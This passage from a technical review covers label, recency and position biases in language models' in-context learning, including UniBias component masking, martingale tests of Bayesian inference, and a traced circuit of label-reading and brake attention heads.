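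A preference of this kind persists with demonstrations. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined 20 pairs of label words in five models, including Llama-3. In 45 combinations of model and word pair, the model collapsed onto one label when given four or more demonstrations. In 33 of them (73%), the model already favoured that label without demonstrations. The model chose the more frequent word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed clearly in frequency. Zhao and colleagues had found that word frequency predicted GPT-3's choices fairly well, so frequency may matter for some sets of labels and not for others.

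*UniBias* suggests that label bias arises in the MLPs and recency bias in the attention heads. Only attention can introduce information about the order of the demonstrations, but an MLP can then strengthen the effect of that order, because the weights of its vectors depend on the heads' output.

Label bias doesn't follow this division exactly either. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that in multiple-choice questions, MLP outputs raised the logits of all the answer letters about equally. The difference between the letters came from a few attention heads, some of which promoted one particular letter.

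### Two heads in one layer

To study recency bias, Zhou and colleagues compared two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B. Each prompt contained one positive and one negative film review, followed by one of 40 queries, half of them positive. Head 29 put much more attention on the label of the last demonstration, whatever the query's class. It still put more attention on the last label when they reversed the demonstrations, and its output raised that label's logit.

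Head 19 gave the two labels almost equal attention on average. Choosing the label that received more attention on each query would have classified 35 of the 40 queries correctly.

Head 19's result is unlikely to be luck, even with only 40 queries. If each of the model's 1,024 heads picked a label at random, the chance of any head reaching 35 would be below one in a thousand. The true rate could still be lower than 35 in 40 if Zhou and colleagues chose this head because it did well on these queries. They did not ablate either head alone, so the comparison shows that a head with recency bias exists, but not how much of the model's bias it causes.

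### How *UniBias* finds and masks biased components

*UniBias* marks a component as biased if it meets three criteria:

- **Relatedness:** the component raises the logits of the label words. The sum of its label logits has to exceed a threshold.
- **Bias:** it raises some label words more than others, by more than a second threshold.
- **Low variance:** its contribution hardly changes from query to query.

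For an MLP vector, the first two criteria depend only on its fixed direction. If $g_j$ is its logit for label $j$ and $\bar g$ the average over the $c$ labels, Zhou and colleagues define the bias as $\frac1c\sum_j(g_j-\bar g)$. This is always zero, because the positive and negative differences cancel, so in practice they presumably used absolute or squared differences. The third criterion uses the vector's weights $m_1,\dots,m_p$ on $p$ queries:

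$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)},$$

the standard deviation divided by the mean. Weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give 0.04, which suggests a constant push toward the same label. Weights of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 give 0.61, which suggests that the vector responds to the query. For an attention head, all three criteria use the label logits of its output at the last token of the prompt.

A head with recency bias meets the third criterion because the demonstrations stay the same while the queries change. Its push toward one label looks constant for that prompt, but it would favor a different label if the demonstrations changed places. The criteria therefore don't distinguish recency bias from a fixed preference for a word. *UniBias* avoids this problem by searching for biased components again for each prompt.

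The method sets the thresholds by a grid search on 20 labelled examples per class. It tries every combination, masks the selected components by setting MLP vector weights and head outputs to zero, and keeps the combination that makes the average label logits most even. Many combinations select the same components. On SST-2, 80 settings for the MLP vectors gave only four different sets. The labels are used only to balance the classes, and about twice as many unlabelled examples worked as well.

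### What masking achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with one demonstration per class, repeating each test with five sets of demonstrations. Average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in Llama-2 13B. Accuracy improved in 23 of the 24 model-dataset combinations, though in several by less than a percentage point. Contextual calibration, a method from Zhao and colleagues that corrects only the output probabilities, averaged 68.5% and 73.1% on the same two models.

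The results also varied less across different demonstrations. The smaller model's standard deviation fell from 6.0 to 0.6 points on SST-2 and from 12.4 to 3.2 on TREC.

Separate tests varied the order of the demonstrations on AGNews and the prompt template on SST-2. Accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points without masking, depending on the kind of change, and by less than 4 points with masking. The eight templates differed in label words as well as layout. Some used "good" or "bad" and one used "yes" or "no", so the range across templates includes the effect of those words. The search for biased components also produces a new correction for each prompt, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that the same heads and MLP vectors are responsible in every order and format.

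In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed the same eight heads in every task, choosing ones that the earlier search had often selected instead of searching again. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 70.8% for the full model to 74.0%, which was most of the gain from the complete method (74.8%).

They also masked the MLP vectors and the heads separately in Llama-2 7B:

| Accuracy | SST-2 | SST-5 | TREC | AGNews | Average of 12 |
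|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 87.2% | 47.0% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 67.1% |
| MLP vectors | 94.2% | 47.1% | 73.0% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Attention heads | 94.2% | 52.7% | 80.7% | 86.3% | 69.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 53.8% | 80.8% | 88.3% | 70.5% |

On SST-5 and TREC, nearly all the improvement came from masking the attention heads. On SST-2, masking either the heads or the MLP vectors alone gave almost the full seven-point gain from masking both.

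### Does better accuracy show the cause?

The SST-2 result shows a weakness in this kind of evidence. If the MLP vectors and the heads each caused half of the problem, masking one should have removed only its half. It seems instead that the model favored one label too strongly, and that removing any large enough contribution to that label restored the balance.

Suppose a model favours "positive" by 0.5 nats because of a late MLP. Masking an unrelated head that also adds 0.5 nats to "positive" would correct the decision threshold but leave the MLP as biased as before. The grid search makes such compensation likely because it selects components by how well their removal balances the output. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their masks with random ones, which would have shown how often masking a set of components improves accuracy by chance.

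Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows that omitting such a comparison can be misleading. The study examined a similar procedure for social bias, in which a model is asked, for example, whether men or women are more trustworthy. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose one group in 76% and 71% of their classifiable answers. When Alam masked random heads from the same layers as the supposedly biased ones, the rate ranged from 64% to 100%. Comparison with a single random set could therefore make almost any selection of heads look effective or harmful.

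Alam also found that prompt wording explained 64% of the variation in the heads' bias score. A head that appears biased under one prompt may not appear so under another, which is a further reason to be careful with scores from a single template.

The logit lens adds another uncertainty, because it misses indirect effects and layer 16 is only halfway through Llama-2 7B. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* reports that in Llama-3, the logit-lens difference between the two labels stayed near zero until the last few layers.

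Ablation avoids that problem but reveals little about a head's function. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head in a Qwen model that seemed to carry the operation in questions about adding and subtracting times. Restoring the head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by ablating it. Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21 nats. But copying an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised the log-probability of that source prompt's answer by 1.34 nats, so the head carried general information about the prompt, not the operation. Similarly, Yu and Ananiadou's ablations show that the heads they studied matter for the choice between "foo" and "bar", but the evidence for similarity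 matching comes from the decoded vectors and the attention scores.

### Biased components in newer models

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, found heads with a preference for "No" in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. They asked the models yes–no questions after an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", and scored each head by

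$$\sum_i\bigl(A_{i,\text{Yes}}+A_{i,\text{No}}\bigr)\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}},$$

where $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention that token $i$ after the instruction gives to the word "No" in it. A head scores high if it attends strongly to both words and more to "No".

Of the 100 highest-scoring heads, 74–80% were the same for questions about general knowledge, mathematics and logic, so the preference hardly depends on the question. The total score of all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "No", with coefficients of 0.36 to 0.63. However, "Yes" came before "No" in the instruction, so a head biased toward the later of two words would also score high.

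Position bias can also favour the first option. Zhou and colleagues found a head in Llama-2 7B that attended most to whichever option came first in multiple-choice questions. This positional bias added to a separate bias toward the letter A, which usually labels the first option.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, applied the masking procedure of *UniBias* to three newer models. They had each model choose the better of two responses and measured how often it made the same choice after the responses were swapped. This measures sensitivity to the order of options, which may have a different source from sensitivity to the order of demonstrations.

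| Same choice in both orders, before and after masking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% → 59.4% | 56.3% → 52.7% | 83.4% → 85.6% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% → 23.0% | 45.5% → 26.1% | 62.1% → 64.0% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% → 65.6% | 70.2% → 55.4% | 85.1% → 91.1% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% → 64.4% | 73.8% → 45.9% | 84.3% → 85.9% |

Masking helped Llama on three of the four benchmarks and helped the larger Qwen model slightly, but it made the smaller Qwen model less consistent on all four. So components that meet the three criteria are not always harmful, or they may also serve another purpose. The researchers used masking as a baseline for their own method, which trains the model with rewards for consistent choices, and they may have tuned masking less carefully than its inventors would have. With their own method, Qwen3-8B made the same choice in 70–90%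 of cases.

The larger Qwen model was the more consistent of the two even before masking. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports the same trend more widely, with position bias generally stronger in models below 32 billion parameters. It also finds that giving each option label equally often in the demonstrations can worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. Balancing the labels removes the majority term from the formula above but leaves the positional term.

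Newer studies suggest that some heads are more prone to these biases than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of heads. The first kind attends to the demonstrations' labels and helps the model identify which labels are possible, while the second attends to the query and helps match it to the right label. A bias toward frequent or recent labels could enter most easily through the first kind, since their attention depends less on the query. The study did not test this by reordering demonstrations. Some heads may counteract recency bias, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found in three models from 2024 and 2025, so a model's overall bias can be smaller than that of its most biased heads.

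Head-level evidence is more limited for format. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) relates differences between prompts to heads whose outputs decode to words that describe the task, and to heads that retrieve information. According to the paper, these heads can't account for all prompt sensitivity, and its method may overlook heads that represent a task in a form that doesn't decode to words.

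## Order sensitivity as a test of the Bayesian account (2024–2026)

A recency bias in an attention head can be consistent with correct inference, because recent demonstrations should get more weight if the rule behind the labels could change partway through a prompt. Whether order sensitivity counts against the Bayesian account therefore depends on the model's assumptions about the demonstrations. The usual version treats them as exchangeable, meaning that every order has the same probability. In 2024 Falck and colleagues tested this version by having language models continue sequences of simple data.

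### Predictions about imagined data

Suppose a model has read 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then generates a flip itself, adds it to the prompt and predicts again. The generated flip holds no new information about the coin, because it came from the model. A single flip may move the prediction up or down, but the average over many generated flips should stay where it was. This is the martingale property, named after processes whose expected next value equals their current value. For observed items $z_1,\dots,z_n$ it requires

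$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

for every $n$ and every $k>0$. The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between.

The counting rule for a fixed unknown rate has this property. After the labels 1, 1, 0, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.6. If the model then generates a 1, the prediction rises to about 0.667, and if it generates a 0, the prediction falls to 0.5. The average, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6.

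If a sequence is exchangeable, swapping items $n+1$ and $n+k$ doesn't change its probability, so the two items must have the same distribution given the first $n$.

The converse fails. Take a learner that starts at $p=0.5$ and moves halfway to each label $z$ it receives, so that its new prediction is $(p+z)/2$. The average of its next prediction is

$$p\cdot\frac{p+1}{2}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{2}=p ,$$

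so it satisfies the martingale property exactly. Yet it predicts 0.44 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.81 after 0, 1, 1. A model can therefore have a strong recency bias and still pass a martingale test. Failing the test, on the other hand, does rule out exchangeability.

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why the martingale property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to predict the rest, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the martingale property fails, the prediction for a patient depends on whether the model generates that patient's result 51st or 100th, even though the order of patients is irrelevant in such a trial.

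### Coins, Gaussian numbers and an invented disease

The experiments used three kinds of data: coin flips that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and patient records for an invented disease. In the records, half the patients had a fever, and 70% of those with a fever had the disease, compared with 30% of those without. Each prompt stated that the items were independent and identically distributed. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in a few tests, GPT-4.

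In the coin and Gaussian tests, the models read 20, 50 or 100 items and wrote 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the observed data. For $J$ continuations of length $m$, one statistic compares the first half of each continuation with the second half:

$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Bigl(g\bigl(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\bigr)-g\bigl(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $g$ is either the value itself or its square, so $T_1$ detects a drift in the average or the spread. The statistic $T_2$ averages $(z_{n+i+1}-z_{n+i+k})\,z_{n+i}$, which shows whether an item is more closely related to the next item than to a later one. Both should be close to zero. Falck and colleagues compared them with 95% intervals from a simulated Bayesian learner.

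On coin flips, the property mostly held over short continuations. The main exceptions were GPT-4, at rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and the smaller GPT-3. Violations became more frequent over long continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many flips as the prompt contained, their output drifted steadily toward 1.

The long continuations are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, 63% of 100-item continuations will contain a failure. Falck and colleagues raised this problem and tried to limit it by removing outlying continuations and concentrating on shorter ones.

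The violations on short continuations are stronger evidence against the Bayesian account. Given 100 Gaussian numbers with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 generated numbers, though the models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the patient records.

Even GPT-3.5's success on the Gaussian data doesn't make it Bayesian. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. Uncertainty about the mean can only raise the variance above 1, so no prior over the mean could have produced these numbers.

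GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of independent coin flips brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks. One would expect this shift if training on data without meaningful order rewards a model for ignoring order.

Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed items before each continuation, which averages out the effect of any particular order, so these tests don't measure how much the order of a prompt matters. The learner that moves halfway to each label would also average zero on both statistics, despite its recency bias.

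A learner that keeps forgetting old flips would badly fail a test of uncertainty, because more data never makes it more certain. Falck and colleagues had models continue sequences of fair coin flips, estimated the rate of 1s from each continuation, and measured how widely the estimates varied. For a Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed rate, this spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observed flips, so four times as many flips should halve it. The spread shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian prediction but didn't match it exactly.

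### Exactly or approximately Bayesian

Before anyone applied the martingale test, reordering experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues had refuted the claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable demonstrations.

The claim that a model is approximately Bayesian needs a limit on the acceptable error. Falck and colleagues propose that errors in the relation between generated items should be small compared with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, because a Bayesian learner's remaining variance is of that order. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the variance of the estimated rate is about 0.005. An error of 0.02 would be four times as large and would make the model's uncertainty meaningless, even if its average prediction were accurate.

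Studies that find approximately Bayesian behaviour often use looser standards. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely changes in models' stated probabilities correlated with the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. Across five model families, the correlation was higher in larger and more capable models. But correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were always half the required size could still correlate perfectly.

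Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

This seems to reverse the coin results, where short continuations were safer, but the two experiments used different starting prompts. The coin prompts contained at least 20 flips, while the multiple-choice prompts began with a question and an example of the output format. When Kim and colleagues supplied five answers that the model had given independently, most of the early drift disappeared. On commonsense questions, accuracy calculated from the repeated answers rose from 50% to 78%, matching the accuracy when they asked each question once.

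They also fine-tuned models to make early predictions match later ones, which greatly reduced the drift but didn't always make the probabilities more accurate. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. For example, a model that always repeated its first answer would satisfy it.

### When recent evidence should count for more

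The Bayesian account can also drop the assumption of exchangeability, so that order carries information. For example, the learner that halves the weight of earlier labels at each step predicts 0.47 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.67 after 0, 1, 1.

Exact Bayesian inference can produce the same kind of recency bias. Suppose that before each new label, the coin has an even chance of being replaced by a new one, whose rate of 1s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin has just been replaced, the next label is a 1 with probability 0.5. If it hasn't, summing over all the possible times of earlier replacements gives a probability of 0.41 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.68 after 0, 1, 1. Averaging each of these with 0.5 gives 0.46 and 0.59. A learner that expects such replacements is therefore right to let order matter, although the halving rule exaggerates the difference between the two orders.

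Forgetting therefore suits ordinary text, where topics drift. When the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt are chosen independently, as in the synthetic prompts of Xie and colleagues, the assumption of drift is wrong, so even correct reasoning from it gives a worse answer.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, estimated how quickly models forget. They gave the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. They then fitted the models' predictions with running counts $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails:

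$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+1[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+1[\text{tails}],\qquad p(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, the rule is ordinary counting. A smaller $\gamma$ means faster forgetting, and after many flips the latest flip has weight $1-\gamma$.

| Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
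| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount on earlier flips as slight, but for the tuned Llama the latest flip would outweigh all earlier ones combined. Instruction tuning made two models discount earlier flips more and the third discount them less. These differences could help explain why an order that works well for one model often works poorly for another.

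But the coin changed halfway through the sequence, so forgetting was useful, and the fits don't show that the same models forget as quickly when the data are stable. Gupta and colleagues also didn't present the same flips in different orders, which would have tested the fitted rule directly.

Their rule discounts the starting assumption along with the flips. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it becomes the learner that moves halfway to each label, which satisfies the martingale property. The halving rule that gives 0.47 and 0.67 always adds one to the weighted number of 1s and two to the weighted total, so the starting assumption keeps its full weight and its predictions drift back toward 0.5 on average. From 0.67, the average prediction falls to 0.62 after one generated label. Both learners have a recency bias, but only the halving rule fails the martingale test, so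 drift in generated data is a poor guide to how strongly a model responds to the order of its prompt.

### A prior that can explain anything

Without limits on the prior, the claim that a model is Bayesian can't fail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and each of its predictions is a ratio of two such probabilities:

$$p(y\mid D,x)=\frac{p(D,x,y)}{p(D,x)} .$$

Any model that predicts one token after another can be described as Bayesian if its prior is defined as its own distribution over texts. Every order effect then counts as correct inference, even in a model that answers "Positive" whenever the third demonstration contains a comma.

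The claim becomes testable when researchers fix the prior before looking at the order effects. They could estimate a model's rate of forgetting on one set of labels, then predict how far reversing the demonstrations in another prompt should move the margin. A learner that is unsure whether the rule drifts should also become less biased toward recent labels as a long prompt provides evidence that the rule is stable. Chung and colleagues found weak order effects in classification with very many demonstrations, which fits this prediction but also fits simple averaging.

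Some results already limit the choice of priors. Falck and colleagues note that with enough data, all reasonable priors over a coin's rate of heads lead to nearly the same uncertainty. GPT-3.5 was too confident after a few flips, as if it had started with a strong and nearly correct prior. But such a prior can't explain why it was less certain than an ordinary Bayesian learner after many flips. This argument applies only to priors over a fixed rate. A prior that allows the rate to drift could keep a learner uncertain after many flips, though it would still have to account for the early overconfidence.

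The wording of the prompts also makes an order-sensitive prior harder to defend. Falck and colleagues told the models that the flips were independent and came from one distribution, so a learner that used this information would have had no reason to expect drift. The models may have ignored the statement. Gupta and colleagues found that base models mostly gave heads a probability of 60–80%, whatever rate the prompt stated. But this is only a limited defense of the Bayesian account, because a model that ignores plain statements in its prompt isn't making good use of its evidence.

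### Bayesian on average over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian for every order. They propose comparing the average of a model's predictions over random orders with Bayesian inference, because a user has to put the demonstrations in some order even when the order means nothing.

Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_\pi$ the model's prediction for order $\pi$ and $\bar q$ the average over orders. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$ is the expected extra loss, in nats, from predicting $q$ when $b$ is correct. A theorem in the revised paper splits the average loss into two parts:

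$$\mathbb E_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\sum_y b(y)\bigl[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb E_\pi\log q_\pi(y)\bigr]\ge 0 .$$

$J$ is the loss that averaging removes. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Given two 1s and a 0, the halving learner predicts 0.47, 0.60 or 0.67, depending on their order. If the rate is fixed, the Bayesian answer is 0.60. Relative to that answer, the three predictions lose 0.015 nats on average, while their mean of 0.58 loses only 0.001. Averaging over orders can thus make the predictions of a learner with a marked recency bias nearly Bayesian.

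The theorem holds for any predictor, so it can't show that language models are Bayesian on average. A model that predicted 0.9 for every order would have $J=0$, and averaging its predictions would not improve them. How close $\bar q$ comes to $b$ has to be measured experimentally.

Chlon and colleagues report that model predictions agree well with Bayesian ones on some simple problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of digits with a noisy linear relation and compared its prediction for the next digit with the exact Bayesian prediction. The expected values of the two predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with 25 pairs and 0.99 with 100, but the most probable digits matched in only 48% and 68% of cases, respectively.

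Order still had a considerable effect. Across rearrangements of the same 20 binary digits, an OpenAI model's next-digit probability had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 200 digits, it was still about 5. Shuffling the labelled demonstrations in two synthetic tasks gave standard deviations of roughly 13 and 19 points.

Their own results also limit how Bayesian such a model can be on a single order. If $q_\pi$ and $q_{\pi'}$ are the predictions for two random orders, then for a two-label task

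$$\mathbb E\,\bigl(q_\pi-q_{\pi'}\bigr)^2\le 2\,\mathbb E_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_\pi).$$

The left-hand side is twice the variance over orders. In the task with the larger standard deviation, the variance was 0.037, so the loss from sending one prompt in one order must average at least 0.037 nats relative to any Bayesian prediction that ignores order.

Averaging predictions over several orders reduces order sensitivity but requires running the model several times. On multiple-choice questions made from a set of maths problems, averaging over eight random orders of the demonstrations instead of using one lowered the loss from 1.54 to 1.49 nats but left accuracy at 43%. The standard deviation of the averaged prediction fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of orders. This happens with any average of independent samples, so it is not evidence for or against Bayesian inference.

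Chlon and colleagues attribute order sensitivity to position encodings. They trained small transformers on coin flips and found practically no variance over orders without an encoding. But these networks used a pooled readout that ignores order when there is no encoding, so their design guaranteed this result. Language models also have a causal mask, which Fang and colleagues found to be the larger source of order sensitivity in their GPT-2 experiments. Even with encodings, the standard deviation over orders in the small networks was at most about 0.1 percentage points, so an encoding evidently doesn't have to make a model as sensitive as the OpenAI model was.

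The first version of the paper made stronger claims, which Torrielli (2025) criticised in detail in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*. That version's central equation added two different kinds of information measure. It also implied that knowing the order makes data longer to describe on average, but extra knowledge can't increase the average length. Its law that violations shrink in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ didn't follow from the proof.

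The experiments behind that law also used the wrong measure, which was how much the log-probability of the next digit changed when the model saw one more digit of context. A perfect Bayesian learner's predictions change too. Under the counting rule, the probability of a 1 rises from 2/3 after a single 1 to 3/4 after two, which changes the log-probability by 0.12 nats without violating the martingale property.

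Torrielli also found the paper's guarantee about data compression too weak. It allowed an excess that grows like $\sqrt n\log n$, but he calculated that a simple code needs only a constant excess. He left out the bits needed to transmit the frequency of 1s. Including them makes the excess grow like half the logarithm of $n$, or about 4 bits for 200 flips. This is still far less than the guarantee allows, so a predictor could meet the guarantee and be much worse than a Bayesian one. The revised paper drops the equation and the $(\log n)/n$ law.

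### Small transformers with a known prior

With synthetic data, researchers can choose the prior. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. They compared the networks' predictions with those of four Bayesian predictors. Two identify which training chain produced the sequence, and two estimate the statistics from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, while the other also uses which states follow each other.

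Identifying a known chain takes less context than estimating transitions from the sequence, but the network has to store every chain in its weights. Networks trained on few chains ended up identifying them, while those trained on many learned to estimate the transitions, which also worked for new chains.

Predictors that use neighbouring states are correctly sensitive to order. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 each contain two 0s and two 1s, so a predictor that only counts digits gives a probability of 0.5 that the next digit is 1 in both cases. But the only observed successor of a 1 is 1 in the first sequence and 0 in the second. If all transition rates are equally likely at the start, the Bayesian probabilities of a 1 are 2/3 and 1/3. The networks trained on many chains first behaved like the counting predictor, then abruptly switched to using neighbouring states through an induction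 head, which comes close to the correct Bayesian answer in this setting.

Gibson and colleagues study the order of single states, but reordering a few-shot prompt moves whole demonstrations, so almost every token keeps its neighbours and the query stays at the end. A predictor based on neighbouring tokens would therefore give nearly the same answer in every order, so this Bayesian model doesn't explain why real language models' answers change with the order.

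## A traced circuit with heads that cause recency and heads that cancel it (2025–2026)

The attention heads that fetch labels from the prompt offer a more direct explanation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), Andrew Gao and William Gao traced how three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) classify short sentences with arbitrary labels. Most prompts had 4, 6 or 12 demonstrations, with equal numbers per class. They found that one group of heads pushes the models towards the latest label and another counteracts that push.

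Gao and Gao mostly worked with pairs of prompts that differed in a single sentence or label. They copied activations from one prompt into the other and measured the change in the margin. For group ablations, they chose the heads using one set of prompts, tested the ablation on a fresh set, and compared the result with ablating random heads from the same layers.

### What a label token stores

In this account, each label position stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. In `good film -> foo`, the position of "foo" stores "foo" and something like "positive". Later heads read the class through their key vectors and the label through their value vectors. This refines the anchor hypothesis by specifying what information collects at a label word and how the model reads it.

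Gao and Gao ran two experiments on Qwen to separate the effect of the labels from that of the demonstration sentences. In the first, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, then copied vectors at the label positions from the changed prompt into the original for eight heads that read the labels. The value vectors moved the margin by −2.16 nats, toward the changed prompt's answer, while the key vectors moved it by 0.56 nats the other way. In the second, they kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. This time the key vectors moved the margin by −0.55 nats and the value vectors by +0.10.

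Replacing the old sentence with a new one from the same class hardly changed the margin (+0.08 nats), so the effect came from the class, not the wording. Controls like this matter because, as Quirke found, an activation can change an answer without carrying the information a researcher has in mind.

About twenty "writer" heads in Qwen's middle layers carry the class from each sentence to its label, and none supplies more than 5% of the effect. Fewer heads carry the query's class. Copying the outputs of two heads from a prompt with a query of the other class produced 40% of the change caused by switching the query itself.

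The model can store only classes it already represents. It never learned labels for properties such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations it was given. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label positions and the query by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

### How the reader heads find a label

Roughly ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of the classes that match. They resemble induction heads but match a class instead of a token. Ablating the twenty strongest readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, which is about the average margin on these prompts, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02 nats.

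The softmax formula gives the attention that a reader should pay to the matching labels. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ follow a sentence of the query's class. Let each matching label score $L$ nats higher than each non-matching one. Then the share of attention on the matching labels is

$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+c},$$

where $c$ stands for the attention sink and all the other tokens. Gao and Gao fitted the constants separately for each head on prompts with 12 demonstrations and two to six classes. The formula then matched the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants also gave good predictions for prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

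The formula failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations. It predicted too much attention for more than nine heads in ten, and the median error rose to 0.15 and 0.13. With $L=1$ and $c=10$, for example, it predicts that the share grows from 50% for 6 matching labels out of 12 to 56% for 9 out of 18. In the real models, each head's attention to the sink and its total attention to the matching labels stayed nearly constant, so extra demonstrations mostly split the same amount of attention among more labels. One reader's total attention to the matching labels was 18% with six of them and 19% with nine.

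This saturation might also limit majority-label bias, since three "foo" demonstrations would attract little more attention than two. But every prompt had equal numbers of demonstrations per class, so the experiments didn't test this.

Gao and Gao conclude that the model looks up labels, and they report no step that resembles gradient descent. However, a lookup by similarity and a single gradient step can be hard to tell apart. When the starting weights are zero, von Oswald and colleagues' batch gradient step also adds up the demonstrations' labels, weighting each by how well its input matches the query. Repeated steps would look different because the model would have to compute its remaining errors on the demonstrations after each one.

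### Readers that favour late labels and brakes that oppose them

The formula gives every matching label the same score, so it predicts the same answer whatever the order of the demonstrations. But the real readers' scores for label positions rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first demonstration to the last. A difference of 0.7 nats gives the last label about twice as much attention as an equally good match at the start.

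The effect on the answer depends on how the labels are arranged. If the score rises evenly by 0.7 nats over 12 demonstrations, six "foo" demonstrations followed by six "bar" demonstrations give "bar" 59% of the attention to labels, before the query's class has any influence. If the two labels alternate and "bar" comes last, "bar" gets only 52%.

This preference is too weak to reproduce the strongest recency bias in GPT-3, where one final Negative demonstration outweighed three Positive ones. To outweigh them, the last label would need more than three times as much attention as each of the others. It would get only 2.3 times as much, even if the full 0.85 nats separated the last demonstration from the other three. GPT-3 may have had a steeper preference, or other parts of the network may have added to the bias.

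Twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract the readers by lowering the logit of the most recent label. Ablating all 24 raised the average margin by 1.39 nats (from about 0.7 to about 2.1), compared with 0.22 for random heads. The model then preferred whichever label came last.

It may seem strange that the model becomes more biased while its average margin triples. Let $z$ be $+1$ when the correct label comes last and $-1$ when the other label does, and write the margin as

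$$\text{margin}=s+bz .$$

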